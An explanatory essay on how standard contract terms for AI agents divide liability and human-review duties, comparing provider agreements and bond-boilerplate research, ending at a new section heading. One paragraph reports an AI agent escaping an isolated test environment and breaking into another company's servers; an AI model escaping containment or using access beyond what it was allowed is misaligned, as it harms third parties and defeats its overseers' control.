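# How early standard contract terms could fix who bears the risk of AI agents and who oversees them

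## Contracts for AI agents and what boilerplate is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems, such as sending payments or changing code, rather than only producing text for a person to use. A business that wants one usually gets it from another company under a contract. Much of that contract is boilerplate, wording that lawyers reuse from deal to deal with little or no change. *The Strategy of Boilerplate*, a law review article, points out that even companies with able lawyers sign agreements that consist largely of traditional terms. In a contract for an agent, the reused wording settles who pays when the agent causes harm and who has to check its work.

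If companies widely copy the first contracts for AI agents, the way those contracts divide risk and oversight could become hard to change, even after experience shows that another division would be safer. Nobody has yet followed agent contracts over many years. Most of what researchers know about how standard terms persist comes from other contracts, such as government and corporate bonds, so conclusions about agents have to be inferred.

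Many AI projects already run on existing contracts for IT or for software as a service (programs that a customer rents over the internet), with a few terms on agents added, according to *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, an article by the British law firm Bristows. Even suppliers who negotiate a new contract often start from those forms. Some of the first terms for agents were therefore written for software that acted only when a person told it what to do.

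### The chain from developer to customer

An agent rarely comes from a single company. A developer trains the underlying model and sells it to an agent company, which connects it to tools such as a payment system and sells the resulting agent to a business that uses it in its own operations. Each sale has its own contract, and the agent company is the customer in the first and the provider in the second. There may be several such companies between the developer and the business that uses the agent.

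Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that knowledge of what can go wrong is scattered along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's limits and known failures but not how customers will use it. The agent company adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, but it is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The customer understands its own use best but may never hear of defects found further up the chain. Better communication would only partly solve this problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, notes that some risks arise only when a model operates with particular tools in a particular environment, so the developer cannot fully anticipate them.

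The contracts along the chain can have different terms. Suppose an agent company accepts liability of up to $500,000 to its customer but can recover only $50,000 from the developer whose model caused the failure. The agent company must cover the difference, which gives it a reason to promise customers no more than the developer promised it. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to settle in advance who is responsible when an upstream developer's terms conflict with their own requirements.

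Reed and colleagues use the term "recipients" for people other than the customer who feel the effects of an agent's action but had no part in it. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the examples of a job applicant whom a screening agent wrongly rejects, a supplier that receives an incorrect order, and a shopper who gets misleading information. Some recipients have a contract with the customer, but few will have seen the contract between the customer and the provider.

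### The terms that divide a loss

Four kinds of term matter most. One is the disclaimer, by which a party refuses a promise or a liability that the law might otherwise impose. Software companies commonly supply their products "as is", which means that they make no promise about accuracy, reliability or fitness for the buyer's purpose. Chatbot providers extended this to the text their systems produced. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* identifies a problem with extending it to agents. An agent's "output" is the successful completion of a task, so a provider that disclaims responsibility for output is disclaiming responsibility for what the customer bought.

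A review duty makes the customer responsible for checking an agent's outputs or actions. It also affects who pays for a mistake, because the provider can respond to a complaint by arguing that the customer should have caught it. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, looked at the terms for nine AI coding tools and found that such duties are already common.

A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other. Bristows gives 100% of annual fees as a common level in IT contracts. Some customers bargain for a "supercap", a higher limit for a specified kind of harm such as a data breach.

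An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. A provider may promise to pay if someone sues the customer for copyright infringement, and a customer may promise to pay if someone sues the provider over what the customer did with the agent. Together, all these terms determine the contract's risk allocation.

### An illustration: $900,000 in wrongful refunds

This example uses invented figures and a setting from Bristows, a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. A retailer pays $60,000 a year for the agent, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. Because of a fault for which the provider is responsible, the agent issues $900,000 in refunds to shoppers who were not entitled to them, and the retailer cannot recover the money from them or an insurer.

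The provider owes at most $60,000, so the retailer bears at least $840,000, or 93% of the loss. The whole loss equals fifteen years of fees.

The retailer can bear more, because contracts of this kind usually exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses and named items such as lost profits. These are broadly losses one step removed from the failure. Clifford Chance lists several that a faulty agent is likely to cause, including lost revenue from disruption and the loss of customers after an error. Excluded losses are removed first, and the cap then limits what is left. If the provider persuades a court that all but $20,000 of the refund loss is excluded, it owes $20,000 and the retailer bears $880,000.

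| Outcome of the dispute | Provider pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Breach proved, whole loss recoverable, cap of one year's fees | $60,000 | $840,000 |
| Breach proved, only $20,000 recoverable, same cap | $20,000 | $880,000 |
| Breach proved, whole loss excluded | $0 | $900,000 |
| No breach proved | $0 | $900,000 |
| Breach proved, whole loss recoverable, cap of five years' fees | $300,000 | $600,000 |
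| Breach proved, only $20,000 recoverable, cap of five years' fees | $20,000 | $880,000 |

The exclusion can cost the retailer up to another $60,000 under the low cap, and up to $300,000 under a cap of five years' fees. A customer that negotiates a higher cap but leaves the list of excluded losses unchanged may therefore gain very little.

The fourth row is perhaps the most likely. A cap matters only once the customer has shown that the provider broke the contract, which Bristows thinks is very difficult if the provider followed a defensible process in building and maintaining the agent. The customer must also prove that the breach caused the particular action, even though the system may not behave the same way twice. A review duty adds another obstacle. If the $900,000 went out as 9,000 refunds of $100, checking each one for two minutes would have taken 300 hours, and the reviewer would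 have had to check the correct refunds as well. It is uncertain whether a court would hold a retailer to such a duty when the point of buying the agent was to avoid the work.

### People and public bodies outside the contract

All of these terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. Smith's *Modularity in Contracts* states the general rule that contracts create rights between their parties and not against the world at large. If an agent harms someone outside the contract, that person keeps whatever claim the law gives them, and regulators keep their powers.

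In the U.S. Supreme Court case *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), a grill operator named Eric Baker had agreed to take any dispute about his job to private arbitration. Waffle House fired him after he had a seizure at work, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, sued in its own name. The Court held that the agency could still seek back pay, reinstatement and damages for Baker in court because "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". But it accepted that Baker's later conduct, such as taking a settlement, might reduce what the agency could recover.

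A public authority of this kind has already taken action over harm from an agent. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state alleges a public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety, and it wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A liability cap in OpenAI's customer terms does not limit the state's claim.

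A contract can still determine who ultimately bears the cost of an outsider's claim. Suppose the retailer has promised to indemnify the provider against claims over the refund agent's actions, and a shopper sues the provider over one of those actions and wins $10,000. The provider pays the shopper and bills the retailer, but bears the cost itself if the retailer is insolvent. The shopper has the same claim against the provider whether or not the retailer can pay.

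It is unsettled how often outsiders will win such claims. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company warned investors of possible claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Anthropic also said it was unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind the business that deployed it. Some legislation even overrides terms between the parties themselves, such as those that exclude liability for death caused by negligence.

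### Click-through terms, templates and negotiated contracts

How hard a term is to change depends partly on who has to act. Click-through terms are conditions that the provider publishes and a customer accepts by ticking a box or using the service. One company drafts them and may be able to revise them for all its customers at once. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, warns businesses that a provider may change its terms, its prices or the underlying model, and that they may have little contractual protection when it does. A provider that wished to could therefore remove a click-through term within a week, whether the term was good or bad.

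A template is a model contract, published or kept in-house, that people use to make individual contracts. Templates appeal to people because they are familiar. Common Paper, which publishes templates, compares using one to a house sale that went quickly because the seller and both agents had accepted the form of agreement before they began. Revising a template normally changes only the contracts that people make from it afterwards. Contracts made from the old edition stay in force until they expire or the parties amend them, and some users may keep copying the old edition.

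Negotiation changes terms one deal at a time, and both sides must agree to each change. Clifford Chance expects that customers paying substantial sums may obtain higher liability caps and wider indemnities, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not have that option. Even in negotiated deals, the parties usually start from an existing standard form, discuss only a few clauses and leave the rest unchanged.

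These differences limit how far research on older contracts applies to contracts for AI agents. A government that wants new wording in its bonds has to present it to investors who know the old wording. A software company revising its website terms has no comparable audience. Slow change in bonds is therefore weak evidence of slow change in click-through terms, though it is more relevant to templates and negotiated agreements.

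### Sticky terms and lock-in

Here, a sticky term is one that rarely changes, for whatever reason. A locked-in term is a sticky term that its users would replace if they could all change together at low cost. Writers on contracts do not always distinguish the two. In *Learning in Standard Form Contracts*, Marotta-Wurgler and Dari-Mattiacci (2019) call a term sticky only if it resists change that would make the contract more valuable, which comes close to lock-in. They also stress that some standard terms do change.

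A standard term may last simply because it works well. In *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, Kahan and Klausner (1996) grant that most standard terms seem to work reasonably well, but they doubt that this fully explains why terms last, because they found some in corporate bonds that did not. Such a term may have been poor from the start, or it may have suited its users once and become obsolete. It may also suit most users while a minority who need something different adopt it anyway, because a familiar term has other advantages. They conclude that one must examine a particular term and its origins before explaining why it persists. *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, Choi and Gulati's study of government bonds issued between 1995 and early 2004, offers evidence that parties may adopt a standard provision without preferring it and that standards can change.

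The one-year cap in the refund example could still be standard in 2036 for any of three reasons. Retailers may have found it cheaper to set a daily limit on refunds than to pay a provider for broader cover, which would make the cap sticky but harmless to both sides. The cap may instead persist through lock-in, where retailers and providers both want a higher cap but each hesitates to be the first to use unfamiliar wording. Or providers may prefer the low cap and have the bargaining power to keep it. Coordination, perhaps through a new template, would remedy lock-in but would not change the providers' bargaining power.

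The cap would survive in all three cases, so its survival would not show which one applied. Even if both parties were satisfied with the term, it might not be a good one. Kahan and Klausner qualify the standard economic view that a contract serves society when it serves the people who sign it. They say this holds only if the contract imposes no costs on anyone else. AI agents can harm people who did not sign the contract. A review duty that neither side takes seriously might suit the provider, which gains a defence, and the retailer, which saves 300 hours of checking, while shoppers and suppliers bear part of the risk. The provider and retailer would then have little reason to revise it.

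## What the first agent contracts say about harm and human review

In 2026, companies sold AI agents on terms that made the customer responsible for most of what an agent did and for checking its work. Treude's study of AI coding tools is the most direct survey of these terms. Some of these tools once suggested lines of code and now plan and make whole changes with little supervision, so their terms show how wording meant for an assistant works when it is applied to an agent.

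Treude started from a published list of 90 coding assistants, checked it against industry summaries and kept the tools whose terms were public. That left nine tools and 14 documents, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents separately and sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership of inputs and outputs, responsibility for errors, use of data, and any wording that anticipates automated or delegated use. They discussed doubtful clauses until they agreed. For example, they put OpenAI's statement that users owned the output under ownership, and its requirement that users evaluate the output for accuracy under responsibility.

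Treude found that all nine providers give users whatever rights the provider has in the output and make users responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to indemnify them, and Replit's wording covers any loss the company suffers from a person's use of the platform. Anthropic's consumer terms limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater.

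This arrangement makes sense for a tool that finishes a line of code, because the programmer sees the line before accepting it. Treude found that the terms treat delegation to an agent as ordinary use, so a user is as responsible for a change that an agent planned, wrote and deployed alone as for a single suggestion that the user read and accepted. Anthropic's consumer terms did mention "Actions", including manipulating software, but they put the risk of those actions on the user too.

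Treude calls these findings preliminary. The sample mixes consumer and business terms, and its only Amazon document is a service level agreement from April 2023, before most agents existed. The study is good evidence that the pairing is common in coding tools, but weaker evidence about contracts that companies wrote for agents from the start.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found much the same outside coding. They examined 21 documents, archived on 6 November 2025, containing the terms that consumers in the European Union accept to use Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat or ChatGPT. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service, then worked with an experienced reader of legal terms to settle the 86 places where their answers differed.

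All six providers made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the rules, and liable if a third party complained. None accepted liability for outputs or explained how a user could control them. All reserved the right to change the service without notice. Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it.

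Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot fulfill the responsibility they accept. An output depends on the user's request, but also on the model and on hidden instructions the provider adds. If the result breaks a rule, the user can only reword the request and try again. The argument is strongest for consumers, who cannot negotiate the terms. A business that connects an agent to its own systems has more control and usually has a different contract.

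### Cognition's agreement, clause by clause

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, was in neither sample. Its *Master Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on 8 June, defines "Output" to include actions as well as code and suggestions, so each clause about output also applies to what the agent does.

Clause 2.4 requires the customer to evaluate whether any output suits the purpose before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Cognition disclaims liability for the consequences of the customer's "acceptance of or failure to review Output". The disclaimer covers a customer that skipped the review as well as one that reviewed carefully but missed the fault. It seems to leave out only output that the customer rejected, which seldom does harm.

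The clause is workable for code because a programmer can read the agent's proposed change before the company uses it. But an action may take effect as soon as the agent performs it. If the agent deletes a database table, nobody can evaluate the deletion before "use". The customer could comply only by making the agent ask first or by denying it permission to delete. The agreement does not specify which actions need a person's approval, so the parties would probably argue about that after the loss.

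The customer would also struggle to show that Cognition had broken a promise. The company warrants only that it legally exists and has authority to sign. It does not promise that the agent will be accurate or achieve any intended result.

Cognition promises to defend the customer against claims that its service infringes someone's patents, copyrights or trade secrets, but excludes claims arising from "Customer Data", which the contract defines to include outputs. A claim that the agent's code copies another company's software therefore appears to fall outside Cognition's promise and within the customer's own promise to indemnify Cognition if Customer Data infringes. Cognition offers no indemnity for other harm to outsiders, such as the loss of a client's records.

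Cognition's agreement caps liability at the fees paid in the twelve months before the event. A higher cap, twice that amount, applies to indemnities and to breaches of confidentiality, including data and security breaches. Suppose a customer pays $120,000 a year and the agent deletes data that costs $400,000 to rebuild. Cognition would probably owe nothing, because the agreement excludes losses from the loss or recovery of data and makes the customer responsible for backups. The exception is if the customer could prove gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct, for which the agreement sets no limit.

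If the agent instead leaked confidential records at a cost of $400,000, the supercap would limit Cognition's liability to $240,000, and the customer would bear at least $160,000. The customer might not recover even the $240,000, because the list of excluded losses also includes breaches of data security. The customer could argue that a supercap for such breaches would be pointless if Cognition never had to pay for them.

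The standard agreement prohibits customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information about the service, so later buyers may not learn about an earlier customer's bad experience. A customer with enough bargaining power can change any of these terms in the signed order form, which takes priority over the standard agreement.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic terms

OpenAI has added a section to its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, that covers "dots", its name for a kind of autonomous agent, and related features. The monitoring site ConductAtlas, in *API Output Indemnification By OpenAI*, dates this change to 30 September, more than seven months after Treude collected the earlier terms.

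OpenAI now addresses delegation openly, but it still holds users responsible for the actions that agents take on their behalf, as Treude found earlier. Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. If an agent makes a wrong purchase, the user is responsible for the transaction and must raise the error with the bank or payment provider.

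For business customers, these terms supplement a general agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 edition of that agreement made the customer solely responsible for evaluating output and capped each side's liability at twelve months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence. ConductAtlas records that the edition dated 1 January 2026 keeps the cap. The 2025 edition also promised that the service would materially match its documentation, a promise Cognition does not make. A customer could sue for breach of that promise if the documentation described the behaviour that failed.

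The wording on human review has changed across three documents, but all three make the customer responsible for checking. Under OpenAI's older *Business Terms*, customers were to use human review "as appropriate" when they evaluated output. The May 2025 agreement dropped that phrase, and the 2026 agent terms require users to review actions.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also cap general liability at twelve months' fees and require the customer to evaluate outputs. The main sentence of that duty matches Cognition's almost word for word, down to the phrase "including where human review is appropriate". The Anthropic terms are undated, and both companies may have worked from a third document, so the match does not show who copied whom, but it suggests that boilerplate on human review is already spreading among providers. Cognition's version goes further because it adds the disclaimer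 for failure to review and applies to actions. Anthropic's commercial terms define outputs as "responses", so it is less clear whether the duty covers an agent's actions in another system.

| Term | Cognition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability cap | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Indemnity if output infringes intellectual property | Apparently none | Yes, with a condition about safety features | Yes, without that condition |
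| Cap on the provider's indemnity | Twice twelve months' fees | None for infringing output | None |
| Indemnity if an agent's action causes other harm to an outsider | None | None | None |

Customers have less protection when they use beta services, which are features on trial release. OpenAI gives no indemnity for them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also exclude indemnity, and cap the company's liability for a beta service at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. If a provider first releases an agent feature as a beta, the customer bears nearly all the risk during the period when both sides know least about how the feature fails.

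### Indemnities that depend on safety features

OpenAI's indemnity for infringing output lapses if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. Suppose a software company uses OpenAI's models to write code and switches off a filter that blocks text copied from published programs. A copyright owner sues and wins $2 million. The software company has to pay because it switched off the filter. If it had left the filter on, and no other exception applied, OpenAI would have defended the case and paid the full $2 million, because the general cap on liability does not apply to the indemnity.

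A condition like this gives the customer a financial reason to keep a safeguard running. But a customer can also lose the protection unexpectedly, because failing to use a feature is enough to forfeit it. A company therefore has to keep track of what OpenAI offers and decide which features would be "relevant" to a future claim.

Anthropic's indemnity has no equivalent condition. It does exclude claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's breach of the agreement, which incorporates Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, and that policy forbids customers to bypass guardrails intentionally. A customer that deliberately bypassed a filter might therefore lose the indemnity, though one that merely failed to use an optional filter probably would not.

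So far these conditions do little about dangerous actions, because the indemnities cover only intellectual property. A company that turns off the prompts asking for approval before an agent deletes files therefore loses no indemnity for the deletion. A provider could also promise to pay for some of the other harm an agent causes, as long as the customer keeps approval prompts and spending limits on. None of the three providers offers that in its standard terms.

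### When a qualified person must review

Anthropic's policy contains a much more exact review duty for recommendations in areas such as law, medicine, credit and insurance. A person with relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one, must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone gives it to an individual as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation, and the individual must be told that AI was involved. According to ConductAtlas, the current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026.

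For equipment that could physically hurt someone, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch it and stop it at any time. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must work independently of the model, and the equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection. Unlike a general duty to evaluate output, these rules specify who must be present and what that person must be able to do.

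Ignoring the rules can also cost more than ignoring the general duty. Suppose a lender lets an agent built on Anthropic's model reject loan applications without the required review, and a rejected applicant sues Anthropic. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the lender must indemnify Anthropic against claims related to use that violates the policy, and the cap of twelve months' fees does not apply. Anthropic can also suspend the lender's access. But these remedies depend on someone discovering the violation, and the indemnity protects Anthropic rather than the applicant.

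The refund agent in the earlier example would probably fall outside these rules, because sending $100 to the wrong shopper does not involve credit, insurance or medical advice. Only the general duty would apply to the retailer, even though thousands of small errors could add up to a large loss.

### Comparison with ordinary software contracts

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI contracts with ordinary software-as-a-service contracts. The data come from TermScout, a company that sells contract certification.

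| Term | AI contracts | Ordinary software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Provider caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Provider promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Provider promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Provider claims rights to use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

On these figures, AI providers kept roughly the software industry's usual cap on liability but dropped many of the promises whose breach would make them liable. For a customer, the missing promises can matter more than the cap, because the cap applies only once the customer has proved a breach. Mack also reports that only 33% of AI providers offered an indemnity against intellectual property claims, so the OpenAI and Anthropic promises may be more generous than usual.

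These percentages may be unreliable. Mack's article is undated and doesn't say how many AI contracts TermScout studied or how it chose them. With a random sample of 50, the 88% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the seven-point difference in caps could be chance. The 25-point difference in promises about documentation would be much harder to attribute to chance. TermScout also sells certification, so it benefits if buyers believe that uncertified contracts are unfair. The figures cover AI products generally, and contracts for agents may differ.

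### The provider's case

Providers have a serious argument for leaving responsibility with the customer. OpenAI's agent terms begin with the point that users decide how to use an agent and what "access, authority, and instructions" to give it. A small shop might have an agent draft replies for its approval, while a large company might let the same agent send payments without approval. The provider may charge both customers the same price and know little about either setting. The large company can see what is at stake, set a payment limit and decide whether the savings justify the risk.

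If the provider had to cover every loss, customers would have less reason to be careful. A retailer might give its agent unlimited authority to issue refunds if it bore none of the cost of wrongful ones. The provider would then have to charge all its customers for that risk or refuse to sell agents that can move money. A liability cap lets it sell a $60,000 subscription without risking losses many times larger.

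The argument works best for failures that come from the customer's own choices. It is weaker when the fault lies in the model or the provider changes the service. For example, after a retailer has tested its refund agent carefully and set sensible permissions, the provider might replace the underlying model with one that misreads the returns policy. Although the retailer chose the task and the setting, it had no say in the change and may not have known about it. OpenAI's agent terms make the user responsible for this kind of failure as well as for failures caused by the user's own choices.

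Treude proposes dividing responsibility by stage, so that a project's record shows who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who put the result into use. The proposal is for research on software tools and does not settle who should pay, but it would help distinguish a customer that gave an agent too much authority from a provider whose model exceeded a limit.

### Terms that law firms propose for negotiated deals

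Law firms that advise on negotiated contracts propose terms that address an agent's actions more directly. One such term sets the level of approval each action needs. An agent that handles refunds might issue small ones on its own, notify an employee about larger ones, and wait for approval above a set amount.

The approval level has to be chosen carefully. A level of $500 would have caught none of the 9,000 wrongful $100 refunds in the earlier example, while a level of $50 would have sent all of them to an employee. A daily limit of $5,000 on total refunds would have worked better, because the agent would have had to stop after at most 50 wrongful refunds on the first day.

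Another proposal is a duty to keep logs of what the agent did. A useful log would record the instruction, the version of the model, the tools the agent used and any human approval. It could help a customer prove a breach and its cause, or help the provider show that the customer had removed a limit. The contract therefore has to specify who holds the logs and for how long.

Firms also propose suspension rights. Providers already reserve these for themselves. Cognition, for example, may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably determines that there is a risk of harm or liability to itself, or that the customer's use poses a security risk to others. A negotiated clause can also let the customer halt the agent, and can specify whether fees continue while it is off. For the refund agent, a useful clause would let a shift manager stop payments immediately, without first showing that the provider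 had broken the contract.

The parties can agree to test the agent on real cases before launch, without putting its decisions into effect. The refund agent would record what it would have refunded in each case while employees continued to make the actual decisions, and the retailer could compare the two. The trial might reveal that the agent misreads the returns policy before the retailer lost any money. It would not catch a fault introduced by a later model, so the clause would need to require a new trial after major changes.

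Nobody seems to have counted how often companies agree to such terms. Treude and Pandit and colleagues studied published terms, and Mack's figures do not cover approval levels, logs or trials. Published templates for agents, such as the one from the company GitLaw, show what their drafters recommend, which may differ from what companies sign. Most of the concessions that large customers win are in signed order forms and amendments, which the parties normally keep confidential.

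## Why drafters keep old terms

Drafters can already choose terms that suit agents better than older clauses do, such as a daily limit on refunds or a customer's right to stop the agent at once. But they also have to consider how many other companies use a clause, because widely used wording has advantages apart from its content. Most research on standard terms starts from Kahan and Klausner's account of those advantages.

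### Learning and network benefits

Kahan and Klausner call the value a clause gains from past use a learning benefit. Earlier users have found the mistakes in a familiar clause, courts may have ruled on its meaning, and a lawyer can reuse it with little effort. A network benefit comes from other people using the clause while the contract is in force. If thousands of companies still rely on the same wording in five years, many lawyers will know it and courts will keep applying it to new problems.

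These benefits pass from one user to another without payment. The first company to try a new clause pays to draft it and risks a mistake, and later users learn from its experience. Kahan and Klausner therefore see no reason to expect market forces to produce the right amount of standardization.

One can write their account as a condition for a single drafter to switch:

V₁ + L₁ + N₁ − C > V₀ + L₀ + N₀

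V is the clause's inherent value, or what its content would be worth to the drafter if nobody else used it. L is the learning benefit and N is the network benefit. C is the one-off cost of switching, such as legal fees and the time it takes to explain the change to the other side. The subscript 0 marks the old clause and 1 the new one.

Suppose the new clause is inherently worth 5 more than the old one, common use of the old clause is worth 8, and the switching cost is 2. A drafter who switches alone gains 5 but loses 8 and bears the switching cost of 2, ending up 5 worse off. If everyone switches and common use of the new clause becomes worth 8 too, each drafter gains 5 minus the switching cost, ending up 3 better off. Everyone would prefer the new clause, but nobody has a reason to switch first, so the old one is locked in.

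The new clause would take time to build up the full 8. Its network benefit can begin as soon as drafters expect others to use it, but its learning benefit may take years because companies have to use the clause, disagree about it and get rulings. If 5 of the 8 is learning benefit and 3 is network benefit, everyone would be worse off at first even if they all switched together.

| Who moves | Gain from better content | Common-use benefit gained | Common-use benefit given up | Switching cost | Net result |
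|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drafter | 5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −5 |
| Everyone, at first | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Everyone, once the clause is well understood | 5 | 8 | 8 | 2 | +3 |

A new clause may spread even if only some drafters switch at first. This calculation ignores the learning delay and assumes that the benefit of common use is proportional to the share of drafters who use a clause. If a share p already uses the new clause, switching yields 5 + 8p − 2 and staying yields 8(1 − p). Switching is better once p exceeds 5/16 (about 31%). A few large firms that switch together could therefore give the rest a reason to follow.

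Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting*, tested the theory on event risk covenants. These clauses in late-1980s corporate bonds protected investors if a takeover suddenly made the company riskier. They found moderate to strong evidence of switching costs and of learning or network benefits. Underwriters, the banks that bring bonds to market, also significantly influenced which wording companies chose.

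### A provider that controls its own form

The condition is different for a provider that publishes click-through terms, because it can move all its customers to new wording without waiting for another company. Suppose 6 of the 8 in the example comes from having its customers on a single form, which makes support and disputes cheaper to handle. The provider keeps that 6 when it moves them all, so it gives up only 2. It gains 5 from the new wording and pays 2 to switch, which leaves it 1 ahead even if no competitor follows.

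A company may still face switching costs because, as Kahan and Klausner pointed out in 1997, its accumulated experience with a term can make change expensive. For example, a provider's sales staff know how to explain the old cap, and its insurer may have set a premium on the assumption that the cap would stay.

Much of the network benefit in bonds comes from investors and analysts who know the standard wording and can price it. Subscriptions to a coding agent aren't traded, so they lack that part of the benefit. The learning benefit varies by clause. Caps of twelve months' fees have a long history in ordinary software contracts, while wording about an agent's actions is too new for courts to have said much about it. On this theory, the terms that providers inherited from software should be harder to displace than the ones they wrote for agents.

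If a click-through cap survives until 2036, a failure to coordinate is therefore unlikely to be the reason. In the condition, V is the value to whoever decides, and a higher cap can be worth a great deal to customers but have a negative value for the provider.

### The pari passu clause

The best-known test of these ideas involves the *pari passu* clause in government bonds. The clause, whose name is Latin for "on equal footing", promises that a bond will rank equally with the government's other debts. In a corporate bankruptcy the promise has a clear use, because creditors of equal rank take equal shares of the proceeds from the company's assets. Nobody can liquidate a government, so it is much less clear what the promise adds to a government bond.

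In 1983 Peru guaranteed foreign loans to two Peruvian banks, and some years later defaulted. Most lenders agreed in 1996 to exchange their claims for new bonds that paid less, as Bratton recounts in *Pari Passu and a Distressed Sovereign's Rational Choices*. The hedge fund Elliott Associates refused. In September 2000, in *Elliott v. Peru*, a Brussels court barred Peru from paying the lenders who had accepted unless it also paid Elliott a proportionate share. Peru feared the order would force it to default on the new bonds, so it settled.

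The ruling let a single holdout disrupt a deal that most creditors had accepted. Lawyers could have dealt with the risk in later bonds by adding that equal rank did not require equal payment. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, a 2012 book by Gulati and Scott, reports that lawyers made no attempt to clarify the clause in over 90% of the contracts issued afterwards. The title comes from a law-firm partner who told Gulati and Scott that junior lawyers could use the firm's software to produce one of these contracts in three and a half minutes.

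Gulati and Scott drew on more than two hundred interviews to find out why. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, most of the practitioners who drafted the contracts could not give a coherent account of the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. This weakens the case for a learning benefit, since decades of use had taught these lawyers very little. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, argue that copying can even destroy knowledge. Lawyers repeat a phrase by rote until its meaning fades, small variations appear, and a litigant can then persuade a court to adopt a reading no one else expected.

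Gulati and Scott considered explanations based on the efficiency of a shared standard or on economic or psychological barriers to new wording, but concluded that none fitted their findings. They mainly attributed the problem to the business of large law firms, which need a high volume of deals and give individual lawyers little reason to spend time improving a form. *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014), a review of their book, also finds the lawyers' own reasons for inaction unconvincing. It quotes Gulati and Scott's summary of causes, which begins with a lack of investment in research and development.

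Interviews with lawyers may be a poor guide to what lawyers do. *How Markets Work*, by Weidemaier and Gulati, compares the stories elite lawyers tell about their work with the bonds the same lawyers produced. In the stories, lawyers follow industry standards and leave innovation to governments and other outsiders. But the bonds suggest that the lawyers did compete and design new terms.

### What changed after the Argentine litigation

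In 2011, creditors who had rejected Argentina's debt restructuring began to win in New York with an argument like Elliott's. The stakes were now far higher because their reading threatened a market worth trillions of dollars. Yet drafters made no meaningful revisions until late 2014. Choi and colleagues note that trillions of dollars of bonds were issued with the uncorrected wording in the meantime.

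In *Pari Passu Clauses and the Skeuomorph Problem in Contract Law*, Baird (2017) thinks the delay is less puzzling than it looks. Legal experts still considered the risk low after two lower courts had ruled against Argentina. Investors had little reason to study the clause, because it mattered only after a default, and the chance of default affected a bond's value far more. Once the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal, the main participants agreed on new wording within a few months. Gulati and Scott had helped by organizing a conference for them.

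Both accounts fit the condition for switching. The court defeats raised the value of better wording, V₁, relative to the old, V₀. The conference gave each lawyer reason to expect others to switch too, which raised N₁. Both happened before the revision, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed. But the clause's long survival before 2011 is weak evidence of lock-in if, as Baird argues, few people then thought it was worth changing.

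*Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) offers separate evidence that expectations matter. It compares the contracts of public companies with those of companies owned by private equity firms, which are investment firms that buy whole businesses. Widespread change depended on industry-wide events that gave lawyers reason to expect others to revise their clauses. Change also appeared faster where large law firms were involved, perhaps because they could better coordinate the move to a new standard. Large firms may therefore slow change while a standard is settled but speed it up once the standard starts to shift.

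A similar event could change the templates and negotiated contracts for AI agents. If a court refused to enforce a common clause, or a leading provider dropped it, lawyers elsewhere would have reason to expect others to revise their forms too. A provider could revise its own click-through terms without expecting others to change theirs.

Baird compares the pari passu clause to a skeuomorph, a feature that designers carry over from an older product after it has lost its purpose. His example is the tiny handle on a glass bottle of maple syrup, a relic of the heavy jugs that once held the syrup. The duty to evaluate an agent's output is a similar leftover from products that only wrote text. Unlike the handle, the duty is still useful to the provider, which might want to keep it even if it understands that the duty fits agents badly.

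### Lawyers and managers with their own interests

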